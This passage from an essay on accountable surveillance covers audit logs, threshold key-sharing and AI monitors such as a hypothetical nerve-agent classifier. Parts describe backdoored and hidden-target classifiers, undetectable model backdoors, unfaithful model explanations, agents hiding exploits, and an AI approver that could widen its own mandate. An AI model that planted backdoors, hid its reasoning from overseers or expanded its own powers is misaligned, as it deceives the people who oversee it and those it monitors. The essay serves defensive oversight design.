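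But the two could also collude and log nothing, or log a false but consistent story. Frankle and colleagues leave this case to the trial judge, who should check the log before accepting the evidence. This helps only if the evidence reaches a trial, and intelligence agencies may keep what they collect secret forever.

A partial remedy is to make the log entry a condition of getting the data. Under AUDIT, the company hands over data only if the order has a judge's valid signature and the request matches a commitment in the log. This still relies on the company being honest. In 2017, Mark Ryan, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, proposed a stricter version, in which the hardware that holds the decryption key decrypts data only after it receives proof that the request is in the log.

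The nerve-agent monitor's enclave could work the same way. It would decrypt a batch of conversations only after receiving an inclusion proof for an entry naming the batch and the instruction, under a root that the witnesses had signed. The cloud company could then not run the monitor without logging it, unless it broke into the enclave or had a readable copy of the conversations elsewhere.

The inspectorate can also compare records kept by parties with opposed interests. If the cloud company records 110 reports sent and the officials record 109 received, one of the records is wrong. Users' phones could also count the conversations they send. If they count 10 million and the monitor's log contains 9,999,990, ten are missing from the log. This method works only when at least one of the parties wants the records to be accurate. If the company hides those conversations as a favour to a customer,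 the customer will have the phone report a lower number.

### Who reads the log? The case of Flock

The search logs of Flock Safety, an American company, are a large real-world test of logging as a check on surveillance. Its network of about 120,000 cameras records the licence plates of passing vehicles, and police have to give a reason when they search it. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that reason used to appear in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. A Texas sheriff's search could therefore appear in the records of an Illinois town, where a journalist could request it under public-records law. No cryptography was necessary, because thousands of agencies held copies and the searching officer controlled only one copy.

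The logs showed that one Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Flock replied that her family had reported her missing. Reporters at 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches that appeared to serve immigration enforcement. The digital-rights group EFF obtained records of over 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests, though some of these searches concerned threats against the protesters. EFF later found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had used the network more than 375 times to check where pupils lived, over half of their searches.

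These discoveries depended on officers stating their purpose, and many did not. The software required them to enter a reason but accepted any answer. In one set of 11.4 million searches, officers entered only the word "investigation" for more than 14%. EFF judged about 20% of the reasons it reviewed to be similarly vague. International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that officers entered "TBD" for more than 6,300 searches.

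Even accurate entries went unread for months. In September 2026, prosecutors in Indianapolis charged five current or former police officers over improper searches. According to court records cited in Biometric Update's *Flock’s nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny*, one officer had run more than 4,400 searches on his wife, one of her friends and a man he suspected she was seeing. That is about seven a day for 20 months. A count of searches per plate would probably have exposed the searches within weeks.

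The logs are too long for people to read in full. KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026) found almost 1.1 million searches of the city's data in at most six months. The city's own police made 3,570 of them. At one minute per entry, a full-time clerk would need about nine years to read them all.

Software can do some of the work of reading logs. In April 2026 Flock launched Audit Assistance, which looks for searches that differ from an agency's usual pattern. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports firings and arrests after agencies in Georgia began to audit their systems. The Savannah police department fired six employees over misuse that the tool had flagged. But such a tool would probably miss an officer who looks up a former partner once and gives a plausible reason.

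### What Flock and the legislators changed

In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence from a list. It also removed the officer's name, the plate and the free-text reason from the logs it gives agencies when others search their cameras. Colwell (2025), a Flock executive, told customers that this would protect investigations and officers. Those are real concerns, since a published plate number could warn a suspect. But removing those fields also took away much of the information that had let outsiders discover abuses. Flock could have published cryptographic commitments to the removed fields, so that a court or an inspector could still check them later.

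In August 2026 Flock announced further changes, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). By 1 January all police customers will have to use the audit tool, which will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until someone reviews the searches. Officers will have to enter a case code, which had been optional since July 2025, and Flock will flag any emergency override for review. Flock is also cutting the standard retention period for camera data from 30 days to seven, which limits what an improper search can find, whatever reason the officer enters.

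The case code is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because officers can reuse a genuine case number for an unauthorised search, as EFF pointed out in 2025. Members of the public who see the number also learn little without the case file. The list of offences has the same defect, since the software does not verify that the chosen offence is the true one.

Legislators have mostly tried to restrict the searches themselves. Flock said in April 2026 that five states had passed laws on licence-plate readers. Illinois bans out-of-state police from searching its plate data for immigration offences or abortions. According to City of Berkeley (2026) documents, a state audit found in August 2025 that Flock had broken Illinois law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access. Flock also agreed with Senator Ron Wyden to filter out searches of Oregon's data when officers gave a forbidden reason. Wyden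 later called the agreement "meaningless" because officers could easily get around the filter.

Republican members of Congress filed at least two bills on the technology in July 2026. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley said that Flock had admitted to conducting "very little oversight of client searches". Some proposals before Congress would require a warrant, so a judge would assess the reason for a search before it took place.

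A log of stated reasons becomes less informative once the people writing it know who reads it. The ACLU points out that officers learn from each scandal to write less. If the Texas officer had left out the word "abortion", nobody would have noticed the search. In text messages that reporters obtained, another officer complained of losing access to Flock because someone had apparently entered "immigration" under a colleague's account.

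### What an AI monitor should log

An AI monitor's log should record events that ordinary software can observe, and the software should write the entries. A model that writes its own log could leave things out.

| Event | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the model, the instruction or the software | A hash of the new version, who approved it and when it took effect |
| The monitor reads a conversation | Commitments to the text and the answer, the versions in use and any random numbers the model used |
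| The monitor uses a tool or opens other data | The exact request and a commitment to what came back |
| The monitor sends a report | A commitment to the report, its recipient and the time |
| The system blocks an action | What the monitor or a person tried to do, and which rule blocked it |
| The company deletes data | Which items it deleted and when they were due for deletion |

Logs need to record blocked actions because a person who can retry without leaving a trace will eventually find wording that the filter accepts. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, a post on the activist site Have I Been Flocked, claims that Flock does not log the searches it rejects. If that is true, readers of the log see only the reason that the filter accepted.

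The log can remain intact after the company deletes the conversations it describes. The nerve-agent monitor is not allowed to keep anything from a conversation when its answer is "no". Once the company deletes the text and the random number used to make the commitment, the commitment reveals nothing useful, but the log entry still shows that the monitor read a conversation.

Many designers would also log the monitor's explanation for each flag. These explanations are useful leads, but a language model generates them as more text, which need not describe what caused its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Those models are old, but the agents that OpenAI caught hiding their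 exploits in 2026 suggest newer models can have the same problem. Much as an officer can write "investigation", a monitor that flagged users for their religion could write "asks about toxic chemicals" every time.

The inspectorate can test some of these explanations by removing a detail from a flagged conversation, such as a mention of the user's mosque, and rerunning the monitor with the logged versions and random numbers. If the monitor's answer changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete. To test unflagged conversations the same way, the inspectorate would have to choose its sample before the company deletes them.

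## Threshold cryptography and joint approval of wider monitoring

A log reveals an expansion of monitoring only after it has happened. To prevent an expansion, a designer can make it require a key that nobody holds alone. A threshold scheme divides a secret key among n holders so that any t of them can use it together, but fewer than t cannot. In the nerve-agent example, five holders might each have a share, and the authority could add a target only if at least three of them approved.

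### Dividing a secret with a curve

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. Shamir puts the secret where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, because someone who knows only two points on the parabola cannot tell where that is.

Suppose the secret is 8, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The person dealing out the shares picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and gives holder number x the value of

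f(x) = 8 + 4x + 3x².

The five holders get 15, 11, 13, 4 and 1. If holders 1, 2 and 3 pool their shares a, b and c, they can compute 3a − 3b + c = 45 − 33 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17, the secret. Any other three holders can recover it with different multipliers. But if only holders 1 and 2 pool theirs, they know only that the secret is 12 + c. Since c is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible numbers, so is the secret, and no amount of computing power can narrow it down. Apple's photo-scanning design used this method to keep images sealed until an account had enough matches.

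When a holder leaves, the others can add a new random curve whose value at 0 is 0. The secret remains 8, but the departed holder's share no longer works with the new ones. This protects the secret only if the remaining holders delete their old shares.

### Using a key without assembling it

If three holders put the key together to open one record, whoever receives the key can open all the others too. Threshold decryption avoids this because the holders use their shares separately. In the toy version of RSA, the private key 7 turns the encrypted message 31 back into 4. Suppose three holders have the numbers 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. Each raises 31 to the power of their own number and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 4, 16 and 31. The product of these is 1,984, and dividing it by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Nobody had to reassemble the 7, and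 the three partial results don't help anyone decrypt any other properly encrypted record.

Threshold signatures work the same way. If the hash of a new instruction is 5, the holders' partial results are 25, 31 and 5, which combine to 14, the signature the whole key would have produced.

In this example all three holders must take part. Real schemes that accept any three of five holders use shares taken from a curve, with multipliers like those above. The holders can also create the key jointly, so that no dealer can keep a copy. A standard threshold signature does not show which holders signed, which is a drawback for accountability. If the public should know who signed, the monitor can instead require ordinary signatures from any three of five named holders.

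Shamir's secret sharing doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, but threshold decryption and signatures are only as secure as the underlying encryption or signature scheme. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), Anthropic used an AI model to find an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme under review as a possible standard, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. A similar break in the encryption scheme would let an attacker read every stored record without the holders' approval.

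### Approval that an administrator can skip

Many organisations require several people's approval without dividing a key. A program may wait until three managers have clicked "approve", while the whole key sits on the company's server. An administrator who controls that server can fake the approvals or use the key directly. A written policy alone is weaker still, since it relies on people obeying it. Threshold decryption divides the key among several holders, so someone who controls every machine except the holders' own still cannot open an encrypted record.

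A threshold signature does not give quite the same protection, because an operator who can replace the monitor's software can remove the code that checks the signature. The check should therefore run inside an attested enclave.

| Expansion | How the holders can control it | What gets around them |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a flagged conversation | Reports stay encrypted until three holders help to decrypt them | A readable copy elsewhere |
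| Adding a target or type of query | The enclave accepts only instructions with a valid threshold signature | Another program that reads the same conversations |
| Replacing the model | The holders let only an enclave with the approved version decrypt new conversations | A forged attestation |
| Keeping records beyond 90 days | Each day's records have their own key, and the holders delete their shares on time | Three holders who keep their shares, or a copy made after decryption |

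Joint approval cannot control data that somebody can already read, such as the chatbot's conversations if it runs outside an enclave, or a report that an official has opened.

British law can allow access before approval. Under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, an intelligence service can in some cases keep a large set of personal data while a judicial commissioner decides whether to approve its retention. The service may examine the data if that is necessary to obtain approval. If the commissioner refuses, protection of the data depends on the service obeying the decision.

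### The election that nobody could count

A 2025 election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading body of academic cryptographers, showed how a strict threshold can fail. The election, for three directors and four officers, used an encrypted online voting system called Helios (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three had to take part before anyone could read the result.

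Voting closed on 16 November, but one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his part of the key. The association cancelled the election and held it again from 21 November to 20 December, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Yung resigned as trustee, and the association changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. It also promised clearer written procedures for handling keys. The new vote seems to have worked, since RSAC (2026), which runs a large security conference, identified the former vice president, Allison Bishop, as the association's president the following March.

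The association had wanted to stop any two trustees from secretly reading votes. As heise online's *WTF* points out, it seems to have considered this a much greater risk than locking itself out. Readers commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) noticed that the new rule permits the collusion that the old one prevented. One suggested requiring three of five trustees instead.

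### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing their share during a year and a 5% chance of having it captured, whether by theft, bribery or pressure. If all these events are independent, the chance of a lockout with three of three is

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.

With a two-of-three threshold, a lockout requires losing at least two shares, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%. The chance that someone captures enough shares to abuse the key rises from 0.05³ = 0.0125% to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%. The association's change would therefore make a lockout about 50 times less likely and joint abuse 58 times more likely.

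The last two columns of the table do not assume that shares are lost or captured independently. They include a 1% chance that one event, such as a fault in the software that stores the shares, destroys all of them, and a 2% chance that one event, such as a secret government order, captures all of them. Each holder's total risk is still 2% for loss and 5% for capture.

| Shares needed | Lockout, independent holders | Joint abuse, independent holders | Lockout, shared risk | Joint abuse, shared risk |
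|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

If the holders are independent, a four-of-five threshold is better than three-of-three on both counts, but a modest shared risk removes most of that advantage. The chance of joint abuse is then at least 2% whatever the threshold, because a single event can compromise every holder. Adding a sixth holder would help less than moving one of the five to a different country or giving that holder different software.

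For the nerve-agent monitor, the holders might be the inspectorate, a court, a civil-liberties group, a foreign university and the cloud company. If the authority appoints and pays all five, having five holders adds little protection. People can also disagree about who should give approval. In the European Union, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), from 594 scientists, calls for a judicial authority to identify suspects before any scanning.

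Holders also need independent information, because five holders who all rely on the authority's summary of the evidence can make the same mistake. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) reviews surveillance by about 600 public bodies. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, and the government released them only in September 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

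### Publishing a warrant before it takes effect

Threshold decryption leaves no public trace, so three dishonest holders could open records without anyone else noticing. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes a way to make access impossible without publication, and applies it to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read.

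In one design, police ask a judge for a warrant covering certain messages. An approved warrant has no effect until the police activate it by posting two things on a public ledger: a proof that the warrant respects limits fixed in advance, such as a maximum number of targets, and some information about the warrant, which might omit the suspect's name. Even if the police and the judge collude, they have to stay within the limits and post the information.

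The simpler, prospective version covers only messages sent after activation. Before sending a message, a phone fetches the latest police post, which contains the encrypted warrant. The phone then encrypts the message once for the recipient and once for the police. A special form of multi-party computation lets the police read their copy if the warrant covers the message, and otherwise reveals nothing about its contents. The phone cannot detect whether the police can read the message, so it cannot warn a suspect.

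Police often want older messages too. A retrospective system must encrypt a message when somebody sends it and let police decrypt it later if a judge approves a warrant. An ordinary master key could do this, but someone who stole a copy could use it without leaving evidence. Green and colleagues instead use extractable witness encryption, in which a proof that some condition holds serves as the key. Here, the proof must show that a judge has approved a suitable warrant and that the police have published the required information.

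Nobody knows how to build this kind of encryption for arbitrary conditions, and cryptographers think it is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues proved that any retrospective system with their guarantees could be used to build such encryption for a closely related condition. They conclude that retrospective surveillance may be inherently open to abuse.

This result suggests that a new target in the nerve-agent monitor should apply only to conversations that begin after the target is published. Users' phones could check the public log and encrypt each conversation only for an enclave running the published instruction. The authority then could not search last year's conversations for a target it added this year, as long as no readable copies survived.

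### Making each access expensive

Other designs are meant to keep access rare by making it laborious. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) describes a scheme in which each phone secretly picks other people's phones at random as its "delegates", without learning whose they are. To unlock a seized phone, police first need a group of custodians, such as courts and civil-rights groups, to reveal who the delegates are. The police then have to find enough of these phones and ask their owners to take part. The custodians cannot unlock the seized phone themselves.

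This takes up police time and makes strangers aware of what the police are doing. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler consider that awareness necessary because a rich agency can always pay a purely financial cost. They mention an earlier proposal by Charles Wright and Mayank Varia in which the computing needed to open one message would cost between $1,000 and $1 million. At $1,000 each, reading all 10 million of the nerve-agent example's daily conversations would cost $10 billion a day, but reading a single journalist's conversation would cost only $1,000. A price can therefore prevent mass surveillance, but it hardly protects an individual whom the authority badly wants to watch. Opening the monitor's ordinary reports would also cost about $110,000 a day.

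Publishing requests after a delay works better when access is frequent. *SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) describes an anonymity network based on Tor, which hides who is visiting a website. The network stores each user's identity in encrypted form, and only a consortium acting jointly can decrypt it. If police see a crime, they submit a request with their reasons and the consortium votes on it. A public log shows the general level of activity immediately, and the full requests and decisions once they can no longer help a suspect. In tests, the delays for users were imperceptible, and storing two years of identities for a network as large as Tor would take at most 636 terabytes. But citizens would still have to trust the consortium as a whole, and publication only helps them react after the consortium has revealed someone's identity.

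### The access mechanism as a target

Security specialists have long objected that building a way into such systems gives attackers something to steal. Wiretapping systems have already attracted foreign intelligence services and dishonest operators. Dividing the key makes theft harder, but the holders' devices, the software that combines their results and the recipients of decrypted data all remain targets. Green and colleagues say they are not proposing to deploy their design. They add that determined criminals could encrypt their messages separately first, so the system might miss them and still expose everyone else to a new risk.

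Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, replies that police already get into encrypted systems by exploiting software flaws or secretly adding themselves to conversations. These methods leave no one accountable for misuse. He would prefer an explicit mechanism with safeguards that rule out undetectable mass surveillance. His argument is strongest if police give up their existing methods in return, which no cryptographic design can ensure.

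The objection is weaker where an operator can already read everything. Splitting the key to the nerve-agent monitor's reports takes access away from the cloud company's staff. Adding the same monitor to an end-to-end encrypted service would create access that nobody had before, so the objection would apply in full.

### How often approvers refuse

Cryptography can require three key holders to approve a request, but it cannot ensure that they consider it carefully. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied more than 33,000 applications for search warrants that police in Utah had filed electronically over three years. Judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one in ten warrants within a minute of opening them. After comparing review times with the length and complexity of the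 applications, the researchers concluded that judges had not read many of them carefully or in full.

Some quick approvals have innocent explanations. A Utah judge told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that police sometimes submit as many as 70 nearly identical applications about one crime scene, and that he skips to the new sentences. In the newspaper's own set of nearly 300 warrants approved in under 30 seconds, about a third were simple requests for blood samples from suspected drunk drivers. The state's judiciary also told KSL NewsRadio that the later study contained inaccuracies.

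In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024. Requests for communications data, such as who called whom, had risen by 31.5% since 2020. Over the same period IPCO took on new duties without extra money, and it recently cut the number of judicial commissioners and the days they work. The commissioners "refused few applications" in 2023, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

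A high approval rate alone does not prove that review is useless, because officers who expect a judge to read their applications may never submit weak ones. The three-minute median is more worrying because it suggests that reviewers may not be reading the requests, which they must do to recognise a bad one.

When holders approve requests out of habit, a threshold can let through more improper requests than a single holder would. If each holder would approve 90% of improper requests, independently of the others, 99% would pass under a three-of-five rule, because the authority needs only three approvals. Requiring all five would reduce this to 59% but raise the annual chance of a lockout to 9.6%. Adding holders helps only if most of them would refuse an improper request.

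One remedy is to record every refusal and show it to the other holders, so that the authority cannot quietly look for more willing holders. The inspectorate could also secretly include test requests that clearly exceed the mandate and publish how many the holders approved. Above all, the holders must receive few enough requests to read them. They could carefully examine four proposed changes to the mandate a year, but probably not 110 reports a day, so it makes sense to let a fixed rule release ordinary reports and reserve joint approval for expansions of the mandate.

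### Emergencies and expiry

If the monitor finds a plan for an attack the next day, the authority may not have time to get approval from three holders. A common answer is an emergency override that needs fewer approvals, but an attacker can use it too. If any two of the five holders could open everything in an emergency, the chance of joint abuse would rise from 0.12% to 2.3% in the independent case.

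Overrides also tend to become routine. British authorities can mark a request for communications data as "Priority 2" when it is operationally urgent. IPCO reports that they did this increasingly often, until it strained the office's resources and IPCO had to raise it with them.

A safer override would open one named conversation and leave the monitor's target and model unchanged. The system could permit, say, two overrides a month, notify all five holders immediately and publish a cryptographic commitment to the stated reason. Unless three holders confirmed the override within two days, the system would block further overrides. Requiring confirmation cannot undo the disclosure, but it gives the authority a reason not to invent an emergency.

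When monitoring expires by default, anyone who wants it to continue has to persuade others to renew it. The nerve-agent monitor's mandate ends after twelve months, and a threshold scheme can enforce this if the enclave needs the holders' help every month to decrypt the next month's conversations. If fewer than three holders act, the monitor stops. This arrangement also makes the monitor less dependent on an enclave's unreliable clock, because the holders can check the date themselves.

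Automatic expiry achieves little if renewal is also automatic. The way Britain renews long undercover operations is a better model. Before an officer's deployment can be renewed, IPCO inspects the operation, writes a report and obtains a judicial commissioner's approval. The nerve-agent monitor's holders could ask for a year's error rates and a sample of false reports before signing again.

### Should an AI hold a share?

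An AI system could read every request in full, including the seventieth near-copy, and compare it with the mandate in seconds. It would not tire. Human approvers seem to fail at this kind of attention, so there is a good case for giving an AI some part in the process.

Counting the AI's approval towards the three is harder to justify. Whoever controls its instructions or the machine that stores its share can use that share. If the cloud company controlled both, misuse would require only two of the other four holders. The chance of capturing two is 1.4%, about twelve times the figure for five independent holders. The AI would also be vulnerable to prompt injection in the requests it reads. Two copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, so they should not count as two holders. People can be misled too, but the same sentence is unlikely to mislead all five.

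An AI could instead have a veto in addition to the three human approvals. It could then block a bad request that tired people had approved, but it could never replace one of their approvals. *Agent libOS* puts the same limit on a model's judgement. A faulty AI might refuse everything, so four of the five people should be able to overrule it if they record their reasons in the log. The AI monitor should have neither a share nor a veto when a request concerns its own mandate, because it could help to widen its own powers or block a restriction on them.

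## Narrow queries computed by opaque classifiers

Before three holders approve a new version of the monitor, they need to know what it will detect. Its designers may assure them that it computes a single narrow query, but a query can be narrow in several ways.

| What "narrow" can mean | For the nerve-agent monitor | What can secure it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is short | One yes or no per conversation | Fixed forms and caps on reports |
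| The function is fixed | The same model and instruction produce every answer | Commitments with zero-knowledge proofs or attested enclaves |
| The function detects only its stated target | A conversation about a protest never gets a "yes" | No cryptographic tool |

The last of these matters most to the parties being watched. An AI monitor is usually an opaque classifier, a trained model whose decisions nobody can work out from its parameters, so its stated target is only a claim about how it behaves. A proof that the approved model answered "yes" is still valid if that model reacts to protests as well as to its stated target.

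### A photo scanner that recognises one face

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a scanner for illegal photos could have a hidden target. They imagined an attacker who supplies the image-matching model to messaging services, perhaps under a government mandate, and can add a few illegal-looking images to the list of images to match. The model officially recognises edited copies of listed images, as Apple's NeuralHash did, but also secretly flags new photographs of one particular person.

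The team built ten ordinary models and ten that each had a different hidden target, a person picked at random from a public collection of face photographs. They tested the models on photographs of the targets that they had not used in training, and on photographs of more than 7,000 other people.

| Median result | Ordinary models | Models with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
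| Flagged pairs that really were copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the target person found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people matched to known ones | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False matches per million ordinary images | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden task did not noticeably harm the official one or increase the total number of false matches. Nor had the models become general face recognisers, a change an auditor might have spotted. Results varied widely between targets, and only about half of the photographs flagged as the target showed that person. This would matter little to an attacker who is looking for one person and can sort the matches by eye.

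The hidden task works only if the list contains something that matches the target's face. A hundred portraits on a list of abuse images would be conspicuous, but a single entry worked almost as well. The team used pictures of dogs to stand in for illegal images and altered one slightly, so that it still looked like the same dog but had the hash of the target's face. Adding that one image activated the face search, and the model found 67.2% of the target's photographs.

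An auditor could detect the hidden target by running photographs of that person through the system and seeing far too many matches. But the auditor would have to know whom to test for, and a single model built by Jain and colleagues could search for all ten people at once, finding 51.3% of their photographs.

### Can anyone show that a trained model is narrow?

There is a general argument that nobody can prove a trained model detects only its stated target. Each of the argument's four premises is open to an objection.

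A trained model can react to things that its description leaves out. The face-recognising scanner did so by design, but it can also happen by accident. For example, if most of the training examples of nerve-agent help were in one language, the monitor might treat that language as a warning sign. The hidden target probably required an attacker who controlled the training, and most developers are probably honest, but an outsider needs some way to tell which ones are.

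Nobody can tell from a model's parameters everything it will react to. Interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, partly addresses this problem because it can locate some concepts inside them. But finding one concept does not show that another is absent. Jain and colleagues saw no noticeable difference when they compared their models' internal activity on images with and without faces.

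Tests cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. A random sample gives reliable statistics on common faults but, as with sampled proofs, will usually miss a rare one. If the hidden target is a journalist who has five conversations a day, the chance that a sample of 10,000 includes any of those conversations is about 0.5%.

Finally, the rare inputs that tests miss can be the ones that matter, because a misused monitor may target only a few people. The two officials who read the reports could notice one about a journalist who never mentioned chemistry, which is a good safeguard against a hidden target planted by the cloud company or the model's developer. The safeguard fails if the authority itself wanted the hidden target, since the officials work for the authority.

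The argument shows that outsiders have to rely on incomplete evidence when checking for hidden targets, though not that such targets are common. This reliance is most worrying when the party that trained the model also receives its reports.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the right key control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. The company then secretly sells applicants a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves. A similar backdoor in the nerve-agent monitor could let a favoured customer format a message so that the answer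 is always "no".

One of their theorems applies to any classifier. The trainer adds a hidden part that checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if they do. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The theorem assumes that the signature scheme is secure and the tester's computing power is limited. It does not cover a tester who can look inside the model.

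Their other main results cover testers who have all the parameters and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can then distinguish the tampered model from an honest one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and not large language models.

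Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found a backdoor for many deeper networks that even unlimited computing power could barely detect. It lets the trainer change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same, which could be used to cause missed detections or false ones. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- They begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input.
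- Their later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- Their inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Today's large language models do not normally begin with such a layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, in which someone without the key can produce stronger manipulations than the key holder can.

Other replies are more encouraging for auditors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model a secret trigger from those labels, an auditor can learn the trigger the same way, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. However, the auditor first needs examples of inputs that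 set off the backdoor. The result also does not cover attackers who tamper with the parameters or the random numbers, so it helps against an outsider who slips bad data into the training set but not against a dishonest trainer.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, one can pick a random number, say 17, and have the program compute 20 + 17 = 37, then 30 − 17 = 13, and then 37 + 13 = 50. Each step uses numbers that an attacker could not predict, and repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

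This works because addition has a simple structure. The paper's proofs likewise require the true answers to be close to a simple function, such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree, and nobody knows such a function for identifying "practical help with making a nerve agent".

### When the query is a sentence

The attacker in the photo-scanning test had to train a special model. A general language model doesn't need this training because it can already answer almost any question about a text. Changing one or two words of its instruction can change the mandate.

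| Answer "yes" if the conversation gives... | Whom the monitor would flag |
|---|---|
| practical help with making a nerve agent | People getting usable instructions |
| help with making a nerve agent | Also students who ask about the basic chemistry |
| practical help with detecting a nerve agent | Weapons inspectors, doctors and aid workers |
| practical help with making a protest banner | Protesters |

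All four instructions can run on the same model and produce the same one-word answers. A commitment would show that someone had changed the text, but not how much the change mattered, since correcting a comma changes the hash as completely as adding a new target does. The key-holders therefore have to read the new wording. They should also see how it changes the answers to a set of test conversations, because an innocent-looking edit can have a large effect.

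A new model might apply the same instruction differently, for example by drawing the line between "practical" and theoretical help somewhere else. The holders therefore have to approve the model and the instruction together.

A query of this kind also makes the bundling problem unavoidable. A scanner for known files can compare fingerprints and ignore what the files are about, but a model checking whether a conversation helps with a weapon has to read all of it, because any sentence might determine the answer. Even inside an enclave, the model has access to the whole conversation and could answer any other question about it.

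### One true case in a million

So far the nerve-agent monitor has wrongly flagged only one innocent conversation in 100,000. Suppose the rate were 0.1% instead, with one true case in a million as before. Among 10 million conversations there are

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 true cases

and

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false flags.

If the monitor catches all ten true cases, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. A developer could still truthfully advertise the monitor as 99.9% accurate.

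| False-positive rate | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.001% (the rate assumed for the nerve-agent monitor so far) | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Reading 10,000 flagged conversations at two minutes each would take 42 people a full working day, and most of the people they read about would have done nothing wrong. A cap of 200 reports a day would limit that harm, but 200 conversations picked at random from those flagged would include a true case only about once every five days. Ranking the flags by the model's confidence would help if that confidence is reliable.

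A second classifier with the same error rate would reduce the 10,000 false flags to 10 if its errors were independent of the first one's. In practice, both could easily wrongly flag the same chemistry lecture.

### From known images to grooming

The European Union has been arguing over these problems since May 2022, when the Commission proposed a regulation against online child sexual abuse, which critics call "chat control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an independent judicial or administrative authority could issue detection orders requiring a service, even an encrypted one, to scan its users' content. An order could last up to 24 months for abuse material and up to 12 months for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child.

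| Target | How a system recognises it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | It compares perceptual hashes with a list | The list, if they may see it, and the matching errors |
| New abuse images | A trained model judges each image | Error rates on test images |
| Grooming | A trained model judges the conversation | Error rates on test conversations |

People have at least decided which known images belong on the list, whereas a model's output determines what the system flags as new images or grooming. Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* reports that a European Parliament study found current technology highly accurate for known material but not reliable enough for unknown material.

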